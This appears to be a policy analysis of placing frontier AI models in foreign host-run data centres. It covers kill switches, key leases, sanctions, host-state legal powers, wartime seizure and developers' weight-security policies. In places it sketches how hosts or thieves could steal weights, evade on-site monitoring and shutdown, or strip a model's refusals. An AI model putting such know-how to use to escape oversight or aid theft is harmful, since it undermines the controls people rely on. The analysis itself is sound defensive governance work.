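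### Claude inside the Pentagon

A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides unusually good evidence about a model its developer cannot shut down. The two had disagreed over Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

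Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on classified military networks, Newsday reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this as undisputed in its August *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after supplying it, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Its limits on use are purely contractual. The version for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring software cannot block anything.

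Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that it could not shut the model down. But the government had an equally strong interest in proving that it could, and offered no evidence of a technical way to do so. The finding is therefore more reliable than a company's marketing material. However, it concerns American government systems, so it does not establish what Anthropic can do in an AI Factory.

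The customer could stop using the model much more easily. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic on 27 February, several blocked Claude within days. But the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove it, which suggests that a model can spread widely through an organisation's systems.

The dispute continued after proof that there was no kill switch. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that, leaving the kill switch aside, the Pentagon still worried about an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The district court ruled that one designation was unlawful, but another was still before the appeals court in late August.

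If the Pentagon feared that an American company might switch off its software in wartime, a foreign government has more reason to fear this. Anthropic has now supplied Claude to one government without an off switch, so others can ask for the same terms.

American lawmakers may make those terms harder to offer. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or stop frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). A developer could not carry out such an order at an air-gapped site unless it had built in a lease.

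### Microsoft's disputes in 2025

Hosts also remember disputes over ordinary software. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole.

That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. A host that studies only its own law and its supplier's may therefore miss a risk, because sanctions imposed by a third jurisdiction can also interrupt service.

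### What the host wants instead

Many buyers of sovereign systems pay extra so that no one abroad can shut them down. According to KIberblick, a customer running Claude in an AI Factory houses the system on its own premises, but AWS and Anthropic control access to it. If an export ban comes, the customer has no say in the decision. A bank might accept that risk and arrange a substitute, but a ministry that runs its border checks or tax system on the model has good reason not to.

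A developer might promise continuity by agreeing to give six months' notice, keep an older model available, or stop the service only for misuse defined in the contract. These terms would protect a host against a commercial dispute or a change of strategy. But no contract allows a company to disobey its own government, and in June Anthropic had only hours to comply. AWS and Microsoft have promised to contest suspension orders in Europe, but even if they kept their own cloud services running, they could not offer Claude if Anthropic had to withdraw it.

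During the June suspension, customers' best protection was to switch to an older model. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available to customers who had tested their software with one of them. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every system that called the suspended models, including internal tools that did so automatically. A host could also keep an open-weight model on site as a fallback for essential services.

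Software buyers have long used escrow for a similar purpose. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Escrowing the model weights themselves would work badly, because releasing a readable copy would permanently end their secrecy. The agent could instead hold a signing key that renews leases for the existing model in the existing enclave. The host would keep its service without reading the weights, but the model would gradually fall behind newer ones, and someone would still have to fix security flaws in the enclave program.

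If an air-gapped product has no leases, the developer's main remaining power is to withhold the next model. The court found that Claude models cannot be updated like conventional software, so Anthropic has to replace them completely. Withholding the next model gives a developer some influence over a host that wants the latest abilities, but it does not prevent harm from the model already installed.

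### Could both sides share the switch?

*Resourced Authority* notes that whoever holds the licence-signing key has authority over the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject a remote switch because it would concentrate that authority in one place. Dividing the signing power among several parties might answer this objection.

Requiring both the developer and the host to sign each renewal would not satisfy the host, because the developer could still stop the model by declining to sign. If both had to agree to a shutdown, a hostile host would refuse. Adding a neutral party to the shutdown decision would not help, because the stop order would still have to pass through the host's network, where the host could block it.

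A more promising scheme would give signing keys to the developer, the host and a neutral body, and require any two of them to renew a lease. Petrie suggests a similar quorum for chip licences, so that a thief cannot use one stolen key alone. If the developer went bankrupt or had an outage, the host and the neutral body could keep the model running. If the developer wanted to stop the model and the host objected, the neutral body would decide. The host could always stop the model by cutting the power. Since an outage at the developer would no longer prevent renewal, the allowance would need to cover only a loss of contact with the neutral body, so a revoked site could stop sooner.

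Independent reviewers on site could give the neutral body evidence of misuse, but they might need days, and some misuse must be stopped sooner. The contract could let the developer suspend the model without anyone else's approval for, say, seven days, after which the host and the neutral body could restart it. To prevent abuse, the contract could limit how often the developer used this power and require a fallback model to keep running during any suspension.

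Such an arrangement could work for a bank, or for a public agency in a country on good terms with the developer's home country. It could be used to settle commercial disputes and most accusations of misuse. But there seems to be no public example of such an arrangement at a partner site. It would also depend on an enclave that the host cannot break.

It also would not remove the host's exposure to American law. If there were another order like June's, the neutral body could sign with the host after Anthropic withdrew. But American export rules can follow the weights abroad, and a body with staff or assets in the United States would be vulnerable to pressure. If the body were beyond Washington's reach, American officials might refuse to let the weights leave the country.

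A paper from the University of Surrey, written in response to the June suspension, advises countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. A host country and the United States could agree on when Washington may order a shutdown and how much notice it must give. Such an agreement would address the risk more directly than any arrangement of keys, although a later American administration could withdraw from it.

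## What can the host state compel, and what happens in a crisis?

A company that runs a model in a partner facility has to obey two governments. Suppose the US government orders AWS and Anthropic to stop Claude at a foreign site, much as it made Anthropic suspend two models in June. The host government then orders AWS to keep Claude running because hospitals depend on it. Each order may be lawful where it was issued. AWS would risk US penalties if it kept the model running, and the arrest of its on-site technicians if it didn't.

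### What each government can order

Even a democratic host can have extensive powers. In France, anyone who knows the key to encryption that may have been used in a crime and refuses to give it to the judicial authorities faces up to three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. Investigators could more easily use this law to demand a suspect's prompts than the model's weights, which are rarely evidence of what a user did. The French Defence Code also lets the government requisition people, property and services by decree when a threat endangers activities essential to the nation. The government could probably use that power to make an operator keep a data centre running.

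American authorities can also demand the prompts under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data in a provider's possession or control, wherever the provider stores it. But under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. An American warrant for a French bank's prompts could therefore force AWS to break one law or the other.

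Encryption removes part of this conflict, because the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make a provider decrypt data. If AWS cannot read the prompts in an AI Factory, it could hand over only account records and encrypted files. Logs that AWS keeps to detect misuse might be easier to obtain. The Act hardly matters for the weights, since US officials can approach the developer in the United States.

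Written law restrains the state less in the two Gulf countries. The UAE's federal data protection law of 2021 exempts government data and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law allows companies to disclose personal data to public bodies for security purposes. In Abu Dhabi, the state may not need a formal order, because the national security adviser controls the company building Stargate UAE.

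There seems to be no public case of France, the UAE or Saudi Arabia ordering a company to hand over model weights. Brookings plans to map how hosts' legal powers vary, from close allies to adversaries, but has so far described them only in general terms. A developer therefore needs advice on each country's law before it ships a model, and should not assume that an ally's powers are narrow.

### Data embassies

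Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of its jurisdiction. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft law that would allow "data embassies". Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes these as private data centres that host a foreign entity's data and services under a foreign country's law. In the strictest of the draft's three types of site, a "guest country" alone would operate the centre, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025).

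The idea has a small precedent in Estonia, which keeps backup copies of government data in Luxembourg under a treaty that bars Luxembourg's authorities from entering the premises without permission. A similar treaty between Washington and Riyadh could protect a developer from Saudi search warrants and demands for keys. According to EnterpriseAM, a business news service, Bloomberg reported that data embassies could also let the United States control computing power in Saudi Arabia and keep China from obtaining military AI through companies such as Humain.

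A Saudi ministry would gain much less, because its prompts would be subject to American law even in its own capital. A data embassy therefore suits a foreign government or company that wants cheap energy better than a host that wants sovereign AI. Its protection would also be only legal, and a state could break the treaty.

In *Saudi Arabia's Bold Move*, the law firm Ashurst questions how practical the scheme is. The question is hypothetical for now, because *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says the draft has not been enacted, and there seem to be no later reports that it has.

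### What the agreements cover

The United States and the UAE announced a technology framework in May 2025, along with the campus that includes Stargate UAE. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the UAE promised "stringent measures" against diversion, which means passing chips or technology to people not allowed to have them. The two governments also agreed to improve checks on customers' identities and reserved the computing capacity for large American cloud companies and approved providers. These terms determine who may use the chips, but there seem to be no public terms on protecting weights, vetting staff or inspecting the site.

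Microsoft obtained more detailed promises when it invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) reports that the deal included an American seat on G42's board, deeper audits, the removal of technology made by the Chinese company Huawei and the use of Microsoft's Azure cloud. An agreement with assurances to the US and Emirati governments backed the investment. Microsoft told Reuters at the time that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce the agreement through arbitration in London rather than rely on Emirati courts. The full text is not public.

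The US government can add conditions when it licenses chips for export. According to War on the Rocks, the licence for a data centre that Microsoft runs in the UAE restricts access by people from embargoed countries or blacklisted organisations. This is one of the few public licence terms about staff at such a site, but US law normally keeps licence details confidential, so other such terms may exist.

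A new American chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which has long included the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and adds requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. A separate provision requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), says it wants to stop such companies from avoiding the restrictions by renting computers in third countries.

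The rule could affect AI Factories in Brazil, where Petrobras is interested in Claude. It exempts transactions with qualifying recipients that have an American headquarters or parent company, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. AWS could probably use this exemption while it owns and runs the machines. But the rule also covers transfers within Brazil, so Petrobras might need an American licence to take over the machines. That requirement would give the developer some legal protection it did not have to negotiate.

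None of this directly protects the weights. The Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The US government can still act against an individual company, as it did in June.

A rule that China proposed on 16 October applies much more directly to partner facilities. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not offering access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese developer could give a foreign ministry access to a model hosted in China, but might need a licence to install it in the ministry's building.

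*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that a model would face restrictions if it met any one of several tests, including training with at least 10^26 operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Models with published weights would be exempt, but Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceeds the parameter threshold and would not qualify because it is closed. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that China would ban outright the export of core technologies from models trained on sensitive national data.

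Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Exporters must already register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules. A host that chose a closed Chinese model to avoid American export controls could soon depend on a licence from Beijing instead.

In the table, "nothing public" means no such term appears to have been published. Secret annexes or licence conditions may still cover the point.

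| Arrangement | Weights | Staff | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UAE framework (2025) | Nothing public | Nothing public | Nothing public; identity checks cover customers |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement (2024) | Full terms secret | An American board member; other terms secret | Audits, with their scope secret |
| Licence for Microsoft's UAE site | Nothing public | Limits on people from embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations | Nothing public |
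| American chip rule (November 2026) | No specific protection | Nothing public | Reports on exempt transactions |
| China's draft (October 2026) | Licences to deploy restricted, unpublished models abroad | Nothing public | Nothing public |

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of guards and alarms would help a thief. But a developer that places weights at a site needs to see the terms that apply there, and the site's other customers have good reason to ask who may inspect it.

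### Penalties and their limits

A host that broke an agreement could lose future chips, licences, investment and new models. This threat is strongest while the host still has most of its computing capacity left to build, as the UAE does. The threat weakens once a campus is full of chips, because the installed chips keep working. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), says that companies replace servers every three to six years. A host that took a model just after a chip delivery might therefore run it for years before needing new hardware.

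In War on the Rocks, Kody McKinley, a veteran of the US Army and its cyber forces, proposes standard contracts for Gulf sites with automatic penalties. The contracts would require sites to keep the weights in hardware enclaves that an independent party can check, log every access and let American auditors read the logs. Chips would report their location and some of their activity. If a forbidden supplier, employee or jurisdiction became involved, a "snapback" would reduce the site's computing quota and disable sensitive features until someone verified that the problem was fixed.

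With automatic penalties, a host cannot count on diplomats to delay a response or trade it away, and a reduced quota does less harm than a complete shutdown. But the penalty needs a trigger, and a hostile host would try to hide the breach or falsify the report. A false alarm, such as one set off when a contractor sends the wrong technician, could also slow a hospital's service. Giving the host a short period to challenge the evidence for small breaches would make the scheme fairer.

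Snapbacks apply only to the authorised service, so they cannot recover a stolen copy of the weights. Compensation from a London tribunal would not recover it either. These penalties can reduce a host's incentive to steal, but they should supplement technical protection, not replace it.

The proposal would also give Washington much of the surveillance that many hosts want to avoid, since the chips' reports could reveal when a defence ministry was busy. McKinley recommends human rights audits, published summaries and American certification for local staff. Audits could help the people a host might spy on, but a security service is unlikely to welcome them. A host could fairly claim similar inspection rights, for instance to check that the reporting system collects only what the contract allows.

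### The host's leverage over the developer

The host can also gain power over the developer. Brookings warns that if much of America's AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the host countries could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. A developer might also tolerate poor access to logs, or accept a new local approval process, because moving a data centre is slow and expensive.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100 megawatts of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts operating at full capacity. At that rate, closing a 200-megawatt site would cost its operators about $400 million in revenue every month. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate comes from a model built largely on public data, but a loss of that size could make a company hesitate to punish a small breach.

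Gulf states may also gain influence over a developer by financing it, without interfering with its servers. Abu Dhabi has signed agreements with OpenAI on energy, investment and public services, and regional funds are reportedly discussing a share of a $20–30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. But a host that invested in a developer would lose part of its investment if it damaged the company by stealing its model. The UAE's promised investments in American data centres similarly give it something to lose, because Washington could freeze them in a serious dispute.

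This mutual dependence probably makes an open seizure less likely. It deters secret theft much less, because a host that expects to go undetected has no reason to fear a penalty. It could also discourage a developer from investigating a suspicion it would rather not confirm.

### The 2026 war

During the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian attacks in March damaged two AWS sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and AWS still reported disruption in the region in September, according to The Straits Times. Brookings notes that Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was attacked because it supported American military and intelligence operations. An American operator can therefore attract attacks that a local one might avoid, and a civilian customer may suffer because of another customer's work.

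In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and included a map. Two people told Reuters that the map showed the site's correct location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The threat shows that developers can't rely much on keeping a large building's location secret.

The UAE has since reconsidered the whole campus. Reuters reported in September that it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Construction of the first phase was expected to continue with some changes. Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not determine how close the plan was to completion.

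Spreading the facilities across several sites would make it harder to disable them all at once, but each site that holds the weights needs its own guards, trusted technicians and keys. Underground buildings have fewer entrances to watch, but the host would control those entrances, and an inspector could not easily arrive unannounced. The developer could limit the risk by keeping its most valuable weights at one or two sites and using the others for less sensitive models.

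War also makes the sites more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance for $100 million of property in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million after the fighting began. At that rate, covering the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster would cost $1.5 billion, if insurers were willing. In their model of a prolonged war, the UAE falls from first to sixth of ten countries, but its returns are only about 7.8% below those in the United States.

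Commercial reasons to build in the Gulf may survive the war. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in a Saudi business newspaper, says companies in the UAE continued work on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the fighting. Humain says its plans for more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia are on schedule.

### If staff abandon a site or soldiers seize it

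There seem to be no reports that anyone obtained model weights from the damaged AWS sites, but it is unclear whether those sites held any proprietary weights. The attacks are therefore good evidence about interruptions but little evidence about whether weights would stay secret.

A strike that cuts the power would usually protect the weights, because the key and the readable copy in working memory soon disappear. But a ministry under attack may urgently need to restart the model when damaged cables keep the site from reaching a KMS abroad.

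An evacuated building with working generators is more dangerous, because the model can keep running with nobody guarding it. With a 24-hour key lease and a 72-hour allowance, a site that lost its connection could keep readable weights in memory for up to four days. Staff should erase the keys or switch off the machines before they leave. The host may forbid this if it needs the service, so the contract should specify, before any war, who decides and which fallback model stays on.

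If soldiers seize the site, a developer abroad that learns of it quickly can still refuse new leases, reject the site's processors and destroy its own copies of the key to the captured file. This works best if every site has a different data key, because a key stolen elsewhere would not open that file. The developer should decide in advance to refuse any request made under threat, because soldiers could detain local employees, as Myanmar's army did in 2021, to force someone at headquarters to release the key.

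If a host state seizes a facility and then has to switch off a server to fit an interposer, it loses the key in the server's memory, and the developer can refuse to send another. But a host that planned the seizure could fit the interposer during an earlier repair and copy the weights before sending in soldiers. The developer would then have no sign of the theft until the seizure.

Damaged drives remain a risk after the fighting stops. Fire and water may wreck a drive's electronics but leave much of its data recoverable. The weights on it should still be encrypted, but badly configured software may have saved readable fragments of weights or prompts in crash reports and temporary files. A cleanup crew working for the host could also take a drive and list it as destroyed.

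The operator should keep a record of every drive, stored outside the host country, and account for each drive after an attack. Shipping the drives home may be difficult, since the war disrupted ports such as Jebel Ali in Dubai. Shredding them on site would often be safer, with one witness from the developer and another from the host, whose own data may be on the same drives.

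## Which models should be placed in such facilities?

A developer can't remove every risk at a partner site, but it can choose which model to send there. Losing an old model would do much less harm if the host could already download an equally good one for free than losing a new model that can break into well-defended systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies on protecting their weights, but they wrote them mainly with their own facilities in mind.

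### OpenAI's statement on partner countries

In May 2025, OpenAI published a security statement for its partnerships with foreign governments. OpenAI promised several layers of protection, including hardware-backed security and encryption, against hackers, insiders, physical attacks and tampering with supplies. It also said nobody would access its systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval. It promised to evaluate the risks before deploying each new model, because some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments".

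OpenAI can keep the promise about access when it comes to accounts and keys. It could refuse a login to an engineer from G42, the Emirati company building Stargate UAE, but it could hardly veto every electrician or police officer who enters the building.

The promise of a review matters more here because it implies that a partner may get some models and not others. But OpenAI doesn't name any unsuitable models or countries, set a standard for sites to meet, or promise to publish the results. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published a review or refused a model to a partner. It may have good reasons for discretion, since a public refusal would embarrass a friendly government, but without published results outsiders can't tell whether the review is strict or a formality.

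The reviews are based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. A group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the test a partner site must pass may change.

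### Which attackers the developers plan for

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its main security standard, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, with measures to protect the weights from what it calls "non-state threat actors". That month it also narrowed the standard to exclude threats from any insider who is sophisticated or works for a state. Previously, the standard explicitly excluded only insiders who were both.

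Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the standard addresses the danger that many people will use a model without safeguards to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks a jailbreak that works on every request is a more likely cause than theft. It also argues that employees add little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. That argument is reasonable for Anthropic's own offices, but it applies poorly to a partner site, where the host state could order a whole shift of guards and technicians to help steal a model.

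Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce weapons specialists or automate top-level research, it recommends security close to SL4, the RAND level meant to stop most state operations. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic fears less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down and others did not.

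The recommendation also has an exception for members of a credible industry-wide safety regime, against whom a developer need not defend its weights. A host's promise to Washington not to divert chips falls well short of such a regime, although the host might argue that its agreement qualifies.

Google sells its Gemini models for use on customers' premises, so its policy is relevant too. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. This is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model, but it expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks stronger security would hinder innovation too much. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could fully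 automate it.

Google DeepMind also treats a small, private deployment as a reason to expect less risk. This makes sense for misuse, since fewer people can send prompts, but not for theft, because a single private site may hold a complete copy of the weights.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes security controls without saying which attackers they should stop. The controls cover "unreleased model weights", which probably means any weights OpenAI has not published, including those at a partner site. They include encryption of stored and transmitted weights, approval by several people, staff screening and inspections of hosting sites. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention protecting weights while the model runs, when the host has its best chance to read them.

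| Developer | Security target | State attackers | Insiders | Weights in a customer's building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3; SL4 recommended to the industry for some models | Outside ASL-3's main aim | ASL-3 leaves out sophisticated insiders and those working for a state | No separate rule; an officer reviews major deployment partnerships |
| Google DeepMind | SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on ability | Not the target at SL2+ | Extra measures at SL2+ | The level depends on what the model can do, not where it runs |
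| OpenAI | No level named | Not specified | Screening, training and monitoring | Inspections of hosting sites; no separate standard for partners |

All three policies seem to apply to weights wherever they are. But an AI Factory could fully meet Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and still leave the weights vulnerable to theft by the host.

Outsiders could learn more from the report Anthropic publishes every three to six months on the risks of its deployed models, which must cover the models' security and any noteworthy changes to it. Anthropic could use the next report to explain how it weighed the risk of placing Claude on customers' premises, although it may redact details to protect secrets or honour contracts.

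### Which Claude models are on offer

AI Factories offer Fable only in a limited number of regions, a restriction that doesn't apply to the less capable Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Wheatley doesn't explain the restriction. Possible reasons could include Anthropic's rules on storing Fable's traffic, the American export order that suspended Fable in June, or concern about theft. If theft is the reason, region is a crude test of security, because a bank's basement and a guarded government compound in the same country can differ greatly in how secure they are.

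Anthropic is more cautious with Mythos, its strongest model for cybersecurity. Since 30 November, verified American public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a cloud region that American citizens operate, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026). Wheatley doesn't list Mythos among the models for AI Factories.

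OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why a model may be safe to offer over the internet but not safe to place in a partner's building. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Two days later, OpenAI released it broadly with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

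Those protections can stop a suspicious task partway through, and OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But a thief with readable weights could run Astra without the outside checks and train away its refusals, so a review of a partner site has to consider what the model could do with no safeguards. OpenAI seems to recognise this danger, since it required stronger weight protection for work on Astra, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

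### The case for placement

OpenAI's main argument is about influence. OpenAI (2025) launched its programme for governments as an alternative to AI that authoritarian states would use to consolidate power. A ministry that builds its services on an American model will probably keep buying from American companies, and its government has a reason to listen when the developer objects to how it uses AI. The argument is strongest when the host would otherwise choose a Chinese supplier, and weakest when the host is itself authoritarian.

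There are also practical reasons to build abroad. Brookings notes that connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in parts of the United States, and that some counties have stopped approving new ones. A site near its users can also respond faster. But these reasons don't justify letting the host control the building, because a developer could get much of the same benefit from a site in the host country that its own cloud partner owns and guards.

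A partner facility adds privacy and physical control for the host. A health ministry might be able to use a capable model on patient records that it could never send to an outside cloud. If the developer refuses to place the model there, the ministry's patients lose that benefit.

### The case against placement

When the risk is unclear, a developer has good reason to wait, because it can agree to place a model later but cannot take back stolen weights. The drawback is that the host may sign a long contract with someone else in the meantime.

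Much of the harm would also fall on people with no say in the contract. If a thief used a stolen model to attack hospitals in a third country, neither the developer nor the host would suffer most of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will therefore place too many models in partner facilities.

Brookings compares dependence on host countries to the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, although it doesn't expect AI infrastructure to become as concentrated. It worries most about clusters that train models, because they are slow to rebuild. A developer can avoid much of this problem by sending only finished models abroad.

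Outsiders also have to take the developers' security largely on trust. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 policy, asks the company to state which attackers it plans to withstand and to disclose its security incidents. Both requests are reasonable, and more pressing when a company profits from placing its weights where others could steal them.

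### Does refusing achieve anything?

Supporters of placement can argue that refusal achieves little, because the host can download an open-weight model that is only some months behind. The developer would then have no classifiers at the site, no contract and no way to stop the service. Google DeepMind reasons similarly about security in general, and may lower its security target for a model if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection.

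The strength of this argument depends on the gap between the model at the site and the best open model. Suppose open models match a leading proprietary model eight months after its release. Stealing a one-month-old model would then give a thief a seven-month lead over anyone using open models, while stealing a year-old model would gain them almost nothing. If open models took 18 months to catch up, the year-old model would be worth stealing because it would still have a six-month lead.

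A proprietary model's lead over open models is the main reason to buy it, but that lead also makes theft more harmful. If the developer sends only models that open ones have already matched, theft does little harm, but the host has little reason to pay beyond support and convenience. A model far ahead of the open ones would greatly benefit both the host and a thief. Supporters of placement therefore cannot claim both that the model offers the host a great deal and that its theft would hardly matter.

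The gap may also vary by ability. An open model might write a ministry's letters as well as the best proprietary one but be much worse at finding software flaws. Brad Medairy of Booz Allen, an American defence contractor, says American models have a clear advantage over foreign ones at finding such flaws. His company sells cybersecurity services to the government, so he has an interest in making this claim.

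The host would also still have access to open models. A security service could use the monitored model for ordinary work and an open one for anything the classifiers would block. The safeguards would then prevent only misuse that needs the developer's more capable model. They would still be worthwhile, because the most dangerous misuse is likely to need that model.

### A decision worked through

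Suppose the finance ministry of a friendly country wants a model in a government data centre. The ministry would use it to draft documents and check tax records, and its security team would use it to look for flaws in the ministry's software. An American cloud company would run the machines. The developer would hold the decryption key abroad and issue 24-hour leases with a 72-hour allowance for network faults. Open models are eight months behind. The developer could send one of three models.

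| Model | Harm if stolen | Monitoring available | Ability to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 12 months old | Small, because open models have caught up | Classifiers on site; the developer gets only the category of each alert | Stops within 96 hours; an open model could replace it |
| General model, one month old | A seven-month lead for the thief, and perhaps clues to how the developer trained it | The same, but attackers may find new ways past its safeguards | Stops within 96 hours; no open model could fully replace it |
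| Restricted cyber model | Attacks on many well-defended systems in other countries | Poor, because attackers and defenders send similar requests | Stops within 96 hours, but the ministry keeps any flaws it has found |

The developer should place a model only if the expected gain is greater than the chance of theft multiplied by the harm theft would cause. The gain is what placement adds over serving the ministry from a site the developer trusts. If the chance of theft is 5%, the harm must be less than 20 times the gain. At 1% the limit is 100 times, and at 20% it is five times. Nobody has reliable figures for these chances, so a decision is safest when it would be the same across the whole range.

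The older model passes this test easily. The developer should offer it, with classifiers in the enclave, if its safeguards still work against recent jailbreaks.

The restricted cyber model, Mythos, should not be placed in the facility. Anthropic can verify security teams before giving them access on its own service, but at the site the ministry would decide who used the model. People could also keep using it during the 96-hour delay before a shutdown. According to Anthropic, one Booz Allen analyst used an earlier Mythos model to review 138 code repositories in 12 days. At that pace, one person could review about 46 before the model stopped.

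The ministry needs cyber defence because attackers may have similar tools. It could send its code to a restricted model on the developer's service, but that would show a foreign company where its systems are weak. A better compromise would be to use the restricted model abroad only on the public, open-source software the ministry depends on, and to check its private code on site with the general model.

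The current general model is the hard one to decide on. I would place it in a partner facility only if the cloud company registered each processor before delivery, someone independent of the ministry watched every repair, and independent reviewers on site could read the flagged prompts. If the ministry refused these conditions, the developer could serve the model from a trusted site in the same country, or wait before installing it. Installing each general model four months after release would cut a thief's lead over open models from about eight months to four, and the ministry's model would still be well ahead of them.

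Approval should cover one model at one site and expire after a set time. AWS makes new models available to AI Factories when they appear in its regions, so without this limit, a site approved for an old model could get a much more dangerous one as a routine upgrade. The ministry should know the rules before it builds, so it doesn't spend heavily on machines for a model it will never receive.
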